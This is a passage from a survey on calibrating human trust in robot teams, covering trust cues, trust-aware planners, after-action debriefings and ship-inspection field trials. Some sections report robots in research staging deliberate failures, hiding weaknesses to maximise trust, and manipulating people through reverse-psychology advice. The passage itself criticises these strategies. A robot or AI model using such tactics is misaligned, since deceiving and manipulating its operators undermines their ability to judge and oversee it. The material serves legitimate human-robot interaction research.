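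Even a fairly good detector would give many false warnings if overtrust is uncommon. Suppose an operator overtrusts a robot 10% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of these cases but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 100 checks, it would raise 8 correct warnings and 9 false ones. A team of four people and three robots has 12 human-robot pairs to monitor. If nobody overtrusts any robot and errors are independent, the system still has a 72% chance of giving at least one false warning each time it checks all 12.

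### Cues that prompt people to think again

People who overtrust a machine may never find out, because they keep relying on it and don't see how they would have done without it. Okamura and Yamada wanted to break this habit with *trust calibration cues*, signals that appear only when a person seems to trust a machine too much or too little.

They tested the cues in their 2020 pothole experiment, in which bad weather cut the drone's accuracy from 90% to 50%. Under the rule described earlier, people overtrust the drone if they choose it when they would do better themselves, and undertrust it if they do the task themselves when the drone would do better. The experiment tested only overtrust. To avoid reacting to a single choice, the program gave a cue only if the person had chosen the drone at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

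Four groups each received one kind of cue: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a speech bubble that read "This choice might not be a good idea", or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. A fifth group received none. All five groups also had a permanent on-screen indicator of the drone's reliability.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | *d′* in bad weather | Accuracy in bad weather |
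|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Speech bubble | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behavior when the storm began, even though the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. The speech bubble worked best. People who saw it inspected by hand significantly more often than those without a cue, and told potholes from sound road better (a higher *d′*). The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who inspected by hand in the middle of the storm were right about 86% of the time, so there was also room for improvement.

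Whether the bubble calibrated anyone's trust is less certain. Its message criticised the person's choice without giving a reason, so people may simply have obeyed it. The analysis also ended before any return to good weather, so it could not show whether the bubble had just put people off the drone. Those people would have kept working by hand in good weather, when the drone did better. The analysis also excluded 78 of the 194 recruits, who steered off course and inspected too few checkpoints.

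If a program can determine that the person would do better than the drone, designers could have it simply give the person the job instead of asking them to reconsider. Asking makes sense if the person may have information the program lacks, such as that the fog is about to lift.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) supports the general idea, though its experiments used AI advisers rather than robots. People saw arguments for the AI's answer only when their trust was low, or arguments against it only when their trust was high. The supporting arguments reduced under-reliance in every task, the counterarguments reduced over-reliance in almost all of them, and decisions became more accurate. These results are more convincing than a rise in trust ratings, because reliance moved in the direction each person needed.

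Showing cues selectively also saves the operator effort. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring a machine's confidence can add to a person's workload. It describes Pred-RC, a method that decides whether to show the machine's confidence by predicting how likely the person is to rely on the machine with and without that information.

Okamura and Yamada's participants had only one drone. With several drones, a warning about one may lower trust in the others. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reports further results from the experiment with 161 students and four drones. Students who knew one drone was faulty checked the three perfect ones more often than students who knew all four were perfect. A cue in a shipyard should therefore name the robot and the condition, as in "drone, wet plates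 only", although nobody has tested whether this would stop distrust from spreading to the other robots.

### A robot that plans around a person's trust

The order in which a robot does its tasks can also influence trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or move the object themselves.

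The planner is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. It resembles the model in the cross-training experiment, except that the robot can't see part of the situation and has to infer it:

- The *state* consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't.
- The *actions* are the objects it could reach for next.
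- The *observation* is whether the person steps in.
- The *reward* depends on the object and on what happens to it. The team scores nothing if the person steps in.

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to model how trust changes after each success, failure or intervention, and how it affects the decision to step in. The probability that a person leaves the robot alone is

$$P = S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

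where *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object, which depends on their trust. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to two values of *b*.

| Object | Reward if the robot succeeds | Reward if it fails | Chance of leaving it alone if *b* = 50% | Chance if *b* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 68% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 62% |
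| Glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 50% |

A person who doubts the robot will usually let it move a bottle but not the glass. The planner therefore starts with the bottles, where success raises trust at little risk, and leaves the glass until last. After each move, the planner updates its estimate of the person's trust based on what they did and how the robot performed.

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The robot always succeeded. Among 201 people who watched videos online, the trust-aware planner reduced interventions by 54% on the can and 31% on the glass. In a test with a real arm and 20 people, nobody intervened on the can under the trust-aware planner, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Scores were significantly higher with this planner in both experiments.

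Because the robot never failed, every intervention was unnecessary, so these people's reliance became more appropriate. However, their average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two planners. The robot may have benefited simply from reaching for the glass after people had seen it succeed with easier objects. A fixed rule of moving easy objects first might have worked as well without estimating trust, but the experiments did not include one. The evidence that trust helps to predict interventions is also weak. Including trust improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −156.4 to −153.4, and required at least three more parameters.

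A crew could use the same principle by having a new crawler measure plates of known thickness before plates whose thickness is in doubt. Everyone whose trust matters would have to see the easy successes, which an inspector who arrived only for the last plate would miss.

### Highest trust, best score or calibrated trust

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Leaving the glass to this robot scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, while stepping in scores 0. The score is higher if the person distrusts the robot at that moment and steps in, but the robot cannot speak. The researchers therefore let it fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

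The planner with the best expected score first reached for the can to test whether the person would step in. If they didn't, it inferred high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass. Three failures lose at most 0.9 points, so they improve the expected score if they make the person about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass.

A planner designed to maximise trust instead went for the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in and so not see it fail. It averaged −1.65 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.36 for the planner that maximised the score. Maximising trust can therefore reward a robot for hiding its weaknesses. Kalluri also recommends aiming for calibration over high trust, since the simulated team with the best overall score (0.714) was not the one that trusted its robots most.

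The deliberately clumsy robot that Chen and colleagues describe as calibrating trust does so only partly. The person becomes rightly wary of letting it handle the glass, but may also wrongly come to believe that it can't lift a bottle. The model uses one number for trust in the whole robot, which can't fit a robot that handles bottles well and glasses badly. A designer who wants calibrated trust should reward the system for bringing the person's expectation for each task close to the robot's record on that task. The simplest way to do that here would be to put a label on the robot warning that it drops glasses.

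Changing the display does not require staging failures. Akash and colleagues used their estimates to choose how much information the robot showed before each building: its recommendation alone, the recommendation and a danger reading, or both plus seven thermal images. The reward was a weighted combination of decision accuracy and speed. Always showing everything produced the most accurate decisions, while the two sparser displays produced faster ones. The adaptive versions, tested on 197 people, fell between the fullest and sparsest displays on both measures, so they let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed.

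### Webb and Hunt's "good enough" trust

Webb and Hunt's active trust management is a framework that applies the loop to a whole mission, but nobody has yet tested it as a working system. It starts before the mission with the survey, the explanation of the robots and the rules for their autonomy described earlier. During the mission, the system keeps measuring signs of trust, updates its estimates and acts on them. Afterwards, the team uses the logs to check the estimates and actions.

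Each robot would estimate how far it can depend on each teammate and how much each teammate trusts it. If an operator delegates less to a drone or overrides it more often, the drone's estimate of the operator's trust falls. The estimates can include opinions passed along the team, so the drone may estimate that an inspector who has never used it trusts it somewhat because the operator does.

The aim is *satisficing* trust, meaning enough trust for the task at hand. The amount needed changes during a mission, even if people's opinions of the robot stay the same. An operator may trust a drone enough to let it photograph an empty deck but not enough to let it fly near people. The team can correct a mismatch in three ways. It can raise trust, for example with an explanation or a run of successful work. It can lower trust that has become too high, such as by warning people before a task that may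 exceed the robot's abilities. Or it can reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control.

The last option, *variable autonomy*, is the most distinctive because it can make a mission safer without changing what anyone thinks of the robot. Webb and Hunt would use it for any moral choice, such as whether to continue a search or help a civilian leave. They argue that people remain responsible for such choices however much they trust the robot.

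When one person runs several robots, taking control of one leaves less time for the others. Two of the crawlers in the fan-out example take up half of the operator's time. If the drone hands over full control, it needs all of the operator's time, which brings the total to 150%, and the crawlers go without help. A rule for handing over control should therefore take account of whether anyone is free to accept it, and include a safe default, such as landing, for when nobody is.

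Trust can also be calibrated without being "good enough" for the task. Suppose a task requires an operator to expect at least 70% success from the drone, the operator expects 50%, and the drone's true rate is 47%. The operator is almost right, but a system that checked only whether trust was below the required level would try to raise it. Webb and Hunt allow for lowering trust when a robot is a poor match for a task. A system using their framework would also need to check the robot's record before every attempt to raise trust, and hand over control if the record doesn't justify more trust.

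### Explaining why a robot refuses to help

Explaining behaviour that looks like a failure can raise trust. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 people who played a firefighting game with a robot partner for about 20 minutes. The players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building. Half of the players were told only that it was busy, while the others were told that it had to help someone evacuate first.

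| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "Busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did not prevent the initial drop in trust, but it helped trust recover almost completely. The two groups' final ratings differed significantly. Webb and colleagues suggest that people's immediate emotional reaction to the refusal may be separate from their later judgement of it.

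A 20-question trust survey given before and after the game had less clear results. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the drops are too similar to be good evidence that the explanation made a difference. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who received the explanation and fell among the rest.

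The experiment measured how well trust recovered but did not define how much trust the robot deserved. The robot's refusal was reasonable, so players who trusted it less for refusing were arguably too harsh. But they could not see the person it was helping, and a made-up excuse might have restored trust just as well. Players also had to use the robot for the larger fires, so the results don't show whether the explanation affected reliance.

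Refusals are likely to be more common when several people share a robot, since it may be working for one person when another makes a request. A crawler that declines an inspector's request could report that the operator has sent it to plate 12 and that it will be free in six minutes. The inspector could check this and would also learn something about the operator's plans.

### A changing interface can confuse people

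An adaptive display may damage the mental model it is supposed to improve. If the danger reading disappears when an operator's estimated workload rises, the operator may think that the danger has passed or that a sensor has failed. Akash and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which does not include any effect of display changes on trust or workload. They built it from missions in which the display stayed the same, then used it to change the display, sometimes rapidly, from one building to the next.

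The risk is smaller if the system adds a cue to a stable display, as Okamura and Yamada did, than if it removes or rearranges information. Labeling each change with its cause, for example "photographs added because the hull is wet", also helps. Even with both precautions, an operator would not know what a colleague's screen is showing, so a team would still need some part of the display that never adapts. None of these experiments included a question about what people thought the changes meant.

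### Two operators may need opposite corrections

Suppose a drone is right 80% of the time, but the operator expects 95% and the inspector expects 65%. Their average is 80%, so a system that tracked the team's average trust would change nothing, although both people are wrong by 15 points. If the drone made deliberate mistakes that lowered both estimates by 15 points, the operator would be right, but the inspector would be wrong by 30.

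Williams and colleagues found that supervisors may also react differently to the same events. The researchers plan to have robots adjust their behaviour to guide a supervisor's trust to an appropriate level. That could work for one supervisor, but a robot that two people are watching can't behave one way for the operator and another for the inspector.

Separate displays can give each person a different cue, but this might make them think they disagree about the robot. It is often better to show both people the same verified record. A record such as "Right on 80 of the last 100 checked reports" gives the operator a reason to lower their estimate and the inspector a reason to raise theirs. The system doesn't have to detect whose estimate is wrong or in which direction, but this approach does require the 100 checked reports.

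### Adjusting trust can become manipulation

A system that can correct trust can also move it in the wrong direction, as the robot's messages did in Perkins and colleagues' search game. A company that sells robots might well prefer a system that only raises trust.

Manipulation can also emerge without anyone intending it. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier research on two models of how people with low trust might respond to a robot's advice. In the *disuse* model they ignore the advice, and in the *reverse psychology* model they do the opposite. A robot that expects people to do the opposite can get the right result by recommending the wrong action. The research found that trust-aware robots could manipulate people in ways that harm the relationship in the long run.

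The deliberate failures in Chen and colleagues' simulation are a milder example. Nobody explicitly programmed that strategy. It emerged once the robot could fail on purpose and stood to benefit from less trust. The model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. If a crew discovered that the robot had staged some of its failures, they would have to wonder about all the others, and its record would be much less useful as evidence.

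A warning light is no more manipulative than a road sign if it gives people true information that they can check and use to make up their own minds. All training and warnings try to change people's attitudes, but that doesn't excuse staged failures, invented reasons or apologies that have nothing to do with how the robot will perform next. Telling the crew that the system estimates their trust, and recording every cue with the evidence behind it, would let them challenge corrections they think are wrong. It would also discourage designers from using tricks that work only in secret.

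## Debriefing after the mission

A *debriefing*, or *after-action review*, is a structured discussion of what the team meant to do, what happened and why. During a mission, an operator often has to rely on a robot before anyone knows whether it is right. Afterwards, the team has the results of its manual checks, and people who saw different parts of the mission can compare what they saw. The team can include its conclusions in the next briefing.

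### How an after-action review works

The US Army devised the method in the mid-1970s, and Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, outline how it works. A leader decides beforehand what data to collect during the exercise. The review then has five main steps:

1. The leader explains the rules and restates the objectives.
2. The group goes over what was supposed to happen.
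3. The leader asks open questions about what did happen, and draws out different points of view until the group agrees on an account.
4. The group discusses why things happened, especially where performance fell short.
5. The group works out what to do differently and agrees on a plan.

Participants in an exercise may not know how well it went. The U.S. Army Research Institute points out that uncertainty, confusion and stress obscure the links between what individuals did and how the mission turned out.

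Schroepfer and colleagues argue that people's mental models of a robot diverge with experience and that repeated debriefings realign them. The models can diverge even if everyone learns sensibly. Suppose an operator and an inspector both start by believing that a drone's reports are right 80% of the time, and give this belief as much weight as ten checked reports. The operator then sees 20 reports from dry plates, of which 19 are right, while the inspector sees 20 from wet plates, of which 9 are right. The operator's estimate rises to 90% and the inspector's falls to 57%.

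In a good debriefing, they would compare the cases behind their estimates and discover that they had watched the drone in different conditions. Without that comparison, they might average their estimates and agree on 73%, which is too low for dry plates and far too high for wet ones.

### What debriefings do for human teams

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from 31 studies. They counted an activity as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, the aim was to learn rather than judge, the discussion covered specific events, and the information came from more than one source.

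The average effect was *d* = 0.67, where *d* is the difference between performance with and without a debrief, measured in standard deviations. The average person or team with a debrief therefore did better than about 75% of those without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, meaning 25 percentage points above the middle rather than a rise in scores of a quarter.

Three studies had much larger effects than the rest, and removing them changes some of the comparisons.

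| Debriefs | *d*, all samples | *d*, without the three studies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debriefs about teamwork, scored by team performance | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debriefs about teamwork, scored by individual performance | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator (two samples) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 0.54 | 0.54 |
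| With video or other media | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without media | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Matching the debrief to the level at which performance counts still seems to help, but much less than the full sample suggests. The advantage of highly structured debriefs over moderately structured ones almost disappears. A facilitator may help a lot, though two samples are too few to be sure. Debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average, and longer ones did not work noticeably better.

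In 29 of the samples, researchers compared the same people or teams before and after debriefing, so practice could explain some of the gain. But the 17 samples with a separate control group showed a similar effect (0.72, or 0.52 without outliers). Forty of the 46 samples used simulated tasks, and the effect in the six samples from real settings was 0.56.

A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) of 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, found an effect size of 0.79 across several kinds of training outcome. Debriefs again worked better when they matched the level of interest, individual or team. Using objective media to review performance also helped consistently, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found no clear benefit from media. The effects of other features often depended on how trainers combined them.

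These results are a good reason to hold debriefings, but they don't show that debriefings calibrate trust in machines. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli analysed only performance, even though some debriefings aim to change attitudes. A crew could perform better after a debriefing because its members talk to each other more, yet still trust the drone too much on wet plates.

### When a team member can't explain what it did

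Unlike a human pilot, most robots can't explain in a debriefing why they turned back, so the team has to work out the reason from records. Suppose a video shows a drone turning away from plate 38. The operator blames a gust, the inspector blames a low battery, and the video fits both explanations. A log of the wind speed and battery level at that moment might rule one out. A log of the rule that triggered the turn would show why the drone turned, if the designers had programmed it to record that rule.

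The debriefing should keep what the robot recorded during the mission separate from what people or language models inferred later, so that a plausible guess doesn't become part of everyone's mental model.

The US Army has developed several tools for reviewing missions that combine crewed and uncrewed vehicles. *Visualizing Human-Autonomy Team Dynamics Through the Development of a Global After-Action Review* (Taberski, Davis and colleagues, 2021) presents one that shows a mission from above. Soldiers can see the planned paths, how the vehicles moved, when crews used each technology, and statistics. This view is good for showing that a vehicle left its route, but it may not show why.

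*Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams* (Brewer, 2023) describes two further tools. The Toolkit for Continuous Team Assessment (T-CAT) shows a mission's data live or afterwards and lets people mark events as they occur, so they don't have to remember them later. Built-in models also estimate how effective the team is. The Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) tracks trust through questionnaires and through who talks to whom and in what words. Its aims include assessing whether trust is appropriate, but in October 2023 its developers were still planning to add information about the autonomous system's performance. Without that information, the toolkit could show that a crew's trust had fallen but not whether the drop was justified.

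A West Point toolset called Planning Execution to After-Action Review covers a mission from the plan to the debriefing. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues used it in a pilot study with four robots, in which an operator set either waypoints for each robot or a single waypoint for the whole team. When the operator sets a single waypoint, the review needs a log of how the robots divided up the work, because the operator's commands don't contain that information.

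Discussion after a mission can explain trust ratings, as it did in a 2020 army exercise in Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that operators of the robotic vehicles rated them 1.57 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and gunners rated them 3.50. In the after-action reviews, soldiers said they doubted the vehicles' safety and reliability. The systems were new to them and may have given them too little information when something went wrong. An engineer could act on those reasons, whereas the ratings show only that trust was low. The low trust may have been reasonable, because the vehicles were at an early stage and had technical problems.

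The gunners also thought the vehicles' self-driving was poor, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' opinion. Opinions could spread the same way in a debriefing, so team members should write down their own estimates before anyone speaks.

### Sixty-six people and two simulated vehicles

Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested reviews with people who each supervised two simulated ground vehicles on a search mission. The vehicles drove themselves, slowed down at some hazards and stopped to ask for help at others. Participants could take over with a steering wheel and pedals. The vehicles also flagged objects they identified as targets, but made mistakes that participants had to correct. In between, counting people and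 objects in photographs kept participants busy.

After the first mission, an experimenter reviewed four events with each participant and explained what they should have done. The participants were in three groups:

- One group watched a replay in the *Virtual Spectator Interface*. Coloured outlines showed whether each vehicle was driving itself, slowing down, stopped or under human control. The replay also highlighted hazards and showed the participant's own steering and braking.
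- Another group watched an ordinary screen recording.
- The third group had only the experimenter's description.

Everyone then did a second mission on a new map. Average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4. Situation awareness, which the researchers measured by pausing the simulation and asking questions, rose from 22 to 24 out of 30, a borderline result (*p* = .05).

| Average gain | Spectator interface | Screen recording | Description only |
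|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Situation awareness, everyone | 19% | 9.7% | 20% |
| Situation awareness, the 28 people below average at first | 72% | 22% | 42% |

None of the differences between the formats was statistically significant. Dallas and colleagues point to a trend among the people who started with low awareness (*p* = .10) and suggest that the interface helped these people understand the vehicles. This is possible, but percentage gains exaggerate improvements from a low start. A six-point improvement is a 75% gain for someone who starts at 8 points, but a 38% gain for someone who starts at 16. A few very low scorers in one group could therefore account for much of the difference.

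Every group in the experiment had a review, so people may have done better the second time just because they had practised, as Dallas and colleagues acknowledge. The performance score is also hard to interpret. Its formula adds completion time, where less is better, to points for correct flags, and the paper doesn't explain how it converts seconds into points.

The paper reports paired tests, which compare each person with themselves, but gives 130 degrees of freedom. A paired test on 66 people has 65, while 130 fits a test that treats the two missions as if different people had done them. If people who scored well in the first mission also tended to score well in the second, a paired test would give stronger evidence that awareness improved, but it still couldn't separate the effect of the review from that of practice.

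According to the Automotive Research Center's *After Action Reviews with a Virtual Spectator System*, the project's hypothesis was that reviews would improve awareness and thereby performance. Nobody measured trust, but the flags could have provided some evidence about reliance, because the researchers knew which ones were wrong. They could have counted separately how often people corrected wrong flags and how often they left correct ones alone, before and after the review. With only four objects per mission, these counts would have been useful for groups but not for individuals.

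The review may also have been closer to a lesson than a debriefing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli exclude sessions in which a coach simply tells people how to improve. In the study by Dallas and colleagues, the experimenter explained the right action in every format, which might be why the format made so little difference.

### Reviewing an AI agent's decisions

Dodge and colleagues adapted the after-action review for a person deciding when to rely on an AI agent. A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective. The person then repeatedly says what should happen next, watches what happens, explains why, and says what they would change. In the first version, the facilitator also asked whether the person would let the AI make this decision, and this category of decision, for them. At the end, the person sums up what they have learned.

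Participants in two qualitative studies said the process helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the agent's explanations to show that its predictions were wrong. The question about letting the AI decide comes closest to measuring intended reliance, but the researchers dropped it from the second study.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then tested the process against a comparison group. The 65 participants had played strategy games but had never studied AI. They watched an agent play a version of *StarCraft II* and looked for the ten faults in a diagram of its reasoning. Both groups predicted the agent's next move and saw the same diagram. The review group also had to explain why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They worked through the diagram row by row and could label the problems they found.

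| Average per person | Review process | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The share of faults found was about three times as high in the review group. Khanna and colleagues write that the process made people almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group also spent longer on the task, which may explain part of the difference.

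This is the best evidence here that structure helps people spot a machine's faults. It is less clear that structure calibrates their trust, because participants knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. The review group got credit for little more than two faults from its 13 reports. Some of the other reports repeated a fault, but many were presumably false alarms, and someone who leaves a review believing in several imaginary faults may trust the agent too little.

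Both groups made predictions, so the experiment also can't show whether predicting helps. Predictions are still worth including in a debriefing because they record what people expected before they knew the outcome.

### A debriefing for the ship-inspection team

If three robots each deliver 100 reports in a mission, an 18-minute debriefing leaves 3.6 seconds for each report, so the team has to choose which ones to discuss. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, address a similar problem by adding visual analysis to the review process for agents in complex environments.

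In this hypothetical example, the team logs every decision to accept or check a report, together with the reason, before anyone knows the result. Four entries might look like this:

| Report | Decision and reason at the time | Hand check | What to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, dry plate | Accepted, because it is usually right | Right | Nothing |
| Drone, wet plate | Accepted, because there was no time to check | Wrong | Workload, since the inspector did not trust the report |
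| Drone, wet plate | Checked, because the picture was blurred | Right | Nothing, since checking was sensible |
| Crawler | Measured again, because the sensor might have slipped | Right | How to tell when the sensor slips |

Without the reasons, the second entry would look like overtrust and the third like undertrust.

The team then needs a fair record of how often each robot was right, so someone has to check a random sample of the reports that people accepted without checking, as well as the ones they chose to check. If the inspector checks all 30 wet plates and none of the 70 dry ones, the drone will appear to have been right 47% of the time, when it was right on 80 of the 100.

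In this example, the team checks 20 randomly chosen reports of each kind and compares the results with what people wrote down before the mission. The third column shows the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result (a 95% confidence interval).

| Robot and condition | Right | Plausible rate | Operator expected | Error | Inspector expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
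| Drone, dry | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% | 95% | 0 | 70% | −25 |
| Drone, wet | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% | 90% | +45 | 50% | +5 |
| Crawler | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% | 80% | −15 | 95% | 0 |

The record gives good grounds for two corrections. The operator overtrusts the drone on wet plates, and the inspector undertrusts it on dry ones. The operator's 80% estimate for the crawler also looks too low, but it is within the plausible range, so the team should wait for more checks before calling it a mistake.

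Next, the team asks where the two wrong estimates came from. If the operator has flown the drone only over dry plates, their 90% is not evidence about wet ones, so they should drop it instead of averaging it with the new record. The inspector may have remembered the drone's errors on wet plates and assumed it was as unreliable on every surface. The roboticists could then explain why water interferes with the camera, and the team could add a rule to the next briefing that someone must check every report from a wet plate.

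To find out whether the debriefing worked, the team should compare everyone's new estimates with the results of the next mission. If the team used the old results, people could score perfectly by repeating the numbers they had just heard. The team should also see whether the operator now checks reports from wet plates.

At 15 minutes each, 60 checks take 15 hours. The inspector checks wet plates anyway, so only ten of those hours are extra. The team could spread that extra work over several missions, as long as the robots' software stays the same.

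People also have to be willing to give honest reasons. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that people become defensive and share less when they think an assessment could lead to punishment. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a US government guide for healthcare teams, likewise advises against blaming individuals. An operator who expects a manager to read the log might take over from a robot just to look careful, which would make the log useless as a record of reliance.

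### Rare failures, vivid failures and hindsight

A team can learn very little from a single debriefing about how often a rare failure happens. Suppose a crawler loses its grip once in every 300 plates and each mission covers 100. Most missions will have no failure, and after a mission with one, the rate will look like 1%, three times the true figure. The team would need about 900 plates in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 300. It should keep a record across missions and, where possible, combine it with those of other teams using the same crawler.

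A dramatic failure can also take up more of the discussion than it deserves. If the crawler ends up hanging from its safety line and the crew needs three hours to recover it, everyone will remember. But at one such failure per 300 plates, the average cost is 0.6 minutes per plate. Accepting the drone's report on a wet plate costs 53 minutes on average, if 53% of those reports are wrong and each error loses 100 minutes. The drone's errors may not come to light until weeks later, when nobody is thinking about the drone. (If the crawler could fall on someone, the team would of course have to discuss that first, however rare it was.)

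*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think we could have predicted an outcome once we know it. In a debriefing, it can make a sensible decision look careless. An inspector who accepts all 70 reports from dry plates will accept four wrong ones, which lose the team 400 minutes in total. For each one, somebody can point to a shadow in the photograph and say that the inspector should have checked. If the inspector responds by checking all 70, the work takes 1,050 minutes. The debriefing would have taught the inspector to undertrust the drone, and the team would lose 650 more minutes per mission.

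The team can guard against this by looking for the same warning sign in cases that went well. If shadows appear in three of the four photographs that led to wrong reports, but also in 40 of the 66 that led to correct ones, they are little use as a warning. A facilitator can also pause a replay before the outcome and ask someone who wasn't there what they would do.

Another safeguard is to test the supposed cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this with software agents that have failed at a task. A reviewer names the one step they think caused the failure and proposes a different action. The test restores the situation just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue alone. After several replays, the reviewer's score is the share in which the agent succeeds, regardless of how confident the reviewer's explanation was.

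An inspection team could do something similar in a simulator, for example by sending the drone past plate 38 at a different height. The team should also replay the mission unchanged, because a robot that sometimes succeeds by luck might succeed the second time without the change. Even a change that works may not identify the cause, since flying lower could make up for a camera fault. The team can't recreate the exact wind and water around a real ship, so the result also depends on how well the simulator reproduces them.

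## What happened when robot teams were used outside the laboratory

Simulators can only approximate the wind, murky water and lost radio signals that robots meet in the field. Field trials include these conditions, but they make trust harder to assess because researchers seldom know how often each robot was right and can't repeat the mission. The trials provide a good deal of evidence about why people hold back from using robots, but almost none about whether people's trust matched what the robots could do.

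### Ships and ports

CORDIS's *A big step forward for ship remote inspection technologies* describes a trial in which Glafcos Marine, a BugWright2 partner, used drones and remotely operated underwater vehicles on a bulk carrier at the Greek island of Syros. Milena Pappas of the shipping company Oceanbulk Maritime said afterwards that robots could do close-up inspections and thickness measurements faster and more safely, especially high up in cargo holds and in full ballast tanks. Her statement is evidence that the robots are useful, but not that anyone's trust in them is calibrated, because a shipowner can reach that conclusion without knowing how many defects the robots miss.

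Besides the mock-up hull and the navy ship, the project team inspected sugar beet storage tanks as a safer substitute for oil tanks. CORDIS also reports that the Norwegian Coast Guard now uses an underwater drone that combines sonar with imaging. Continued use by an outside organisation is a better sign of reliance than a favourable comment after a demonstration. But this example involves only one type of robot, while the project's thesis is about trust in a mixed team.

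Psychologists on the project interviewed 23 experts from shipyards, inspection companies, shipowners and similar organisations for an hour each. The experts described ship inspection as a traditional trade with little trust in technology. They wanted people to keep choosing which areas to inspect and deciding whether a ship was seaworthy. They expected the crawlers to work fairly independently and the aerial drones less so, which suggests they were already judging each type of robot separately.

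One requirement was a reliability of "100 out of 100", which no test can establish. Even 300 correct readings in a row would only give a team 95% confidence that the crawler is right at least 99% of the time. Demanding perfection can also lead a team to reject a useful robot. If checking a reading takes 15 minutes and a crawler is right 95% of the time, accepting its readings unchecked saves time on average whenever an uncaught error loses less than 300 minutes.

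The experts also worried that testing the robots with their future users too early would make the robots harder to accept, since early failures lower trust. Low trust in an unfinished robot is correct, and it becomes a calibration problem only if it persists after the robot improves. A team could address this by repeating the same test after each major change and showing people the old and new results together.

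Pastra, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *BUGWRIGHT2 remote inspection techniques in medium and small-sized Scandinavian ports*, asked 17 port security officers whether they considered drones and underwater vehicles trustworthy. The officers answered after a presentation about BugWright2 at a training seminar in April 2023. Seven were neutral and six answered "rather yes". Only four of the 17 ports used underwater vehicles, so most officers had little basis for judging them, and a neutral answer may have been the best calibrated one.

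The officers also had to give a single judgement of two very different machines in the poll. But in discussion, they worried about salt, humidity and strong wind for the drones, and about murky water and currents for the underwater vehicles. They could probably have given a useful estimate for each machine in each condition if asked.

BugWright2 planned to study its users. The list of reports in CORDIS's *Autonomous Robotic Inspection and Maintenance on Ship Hulls and Storage Tanks* includes an evaluation by end users, field surveys and observations to support staff training, and tests of the interface using measures such as brain activity and signs that people had lost track of what the robots were doing. These tests could show whether the interface overloaded people. The list doesn't mention comparing each person's trust with each robot's error rate, and CORDIS's summary of the final results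 gives no measure of trust. The claim that debriefings calibrated trust in BugWright2 therefore rests on the account by Schroepfer and colleagues.

### One commander and a hundred robots

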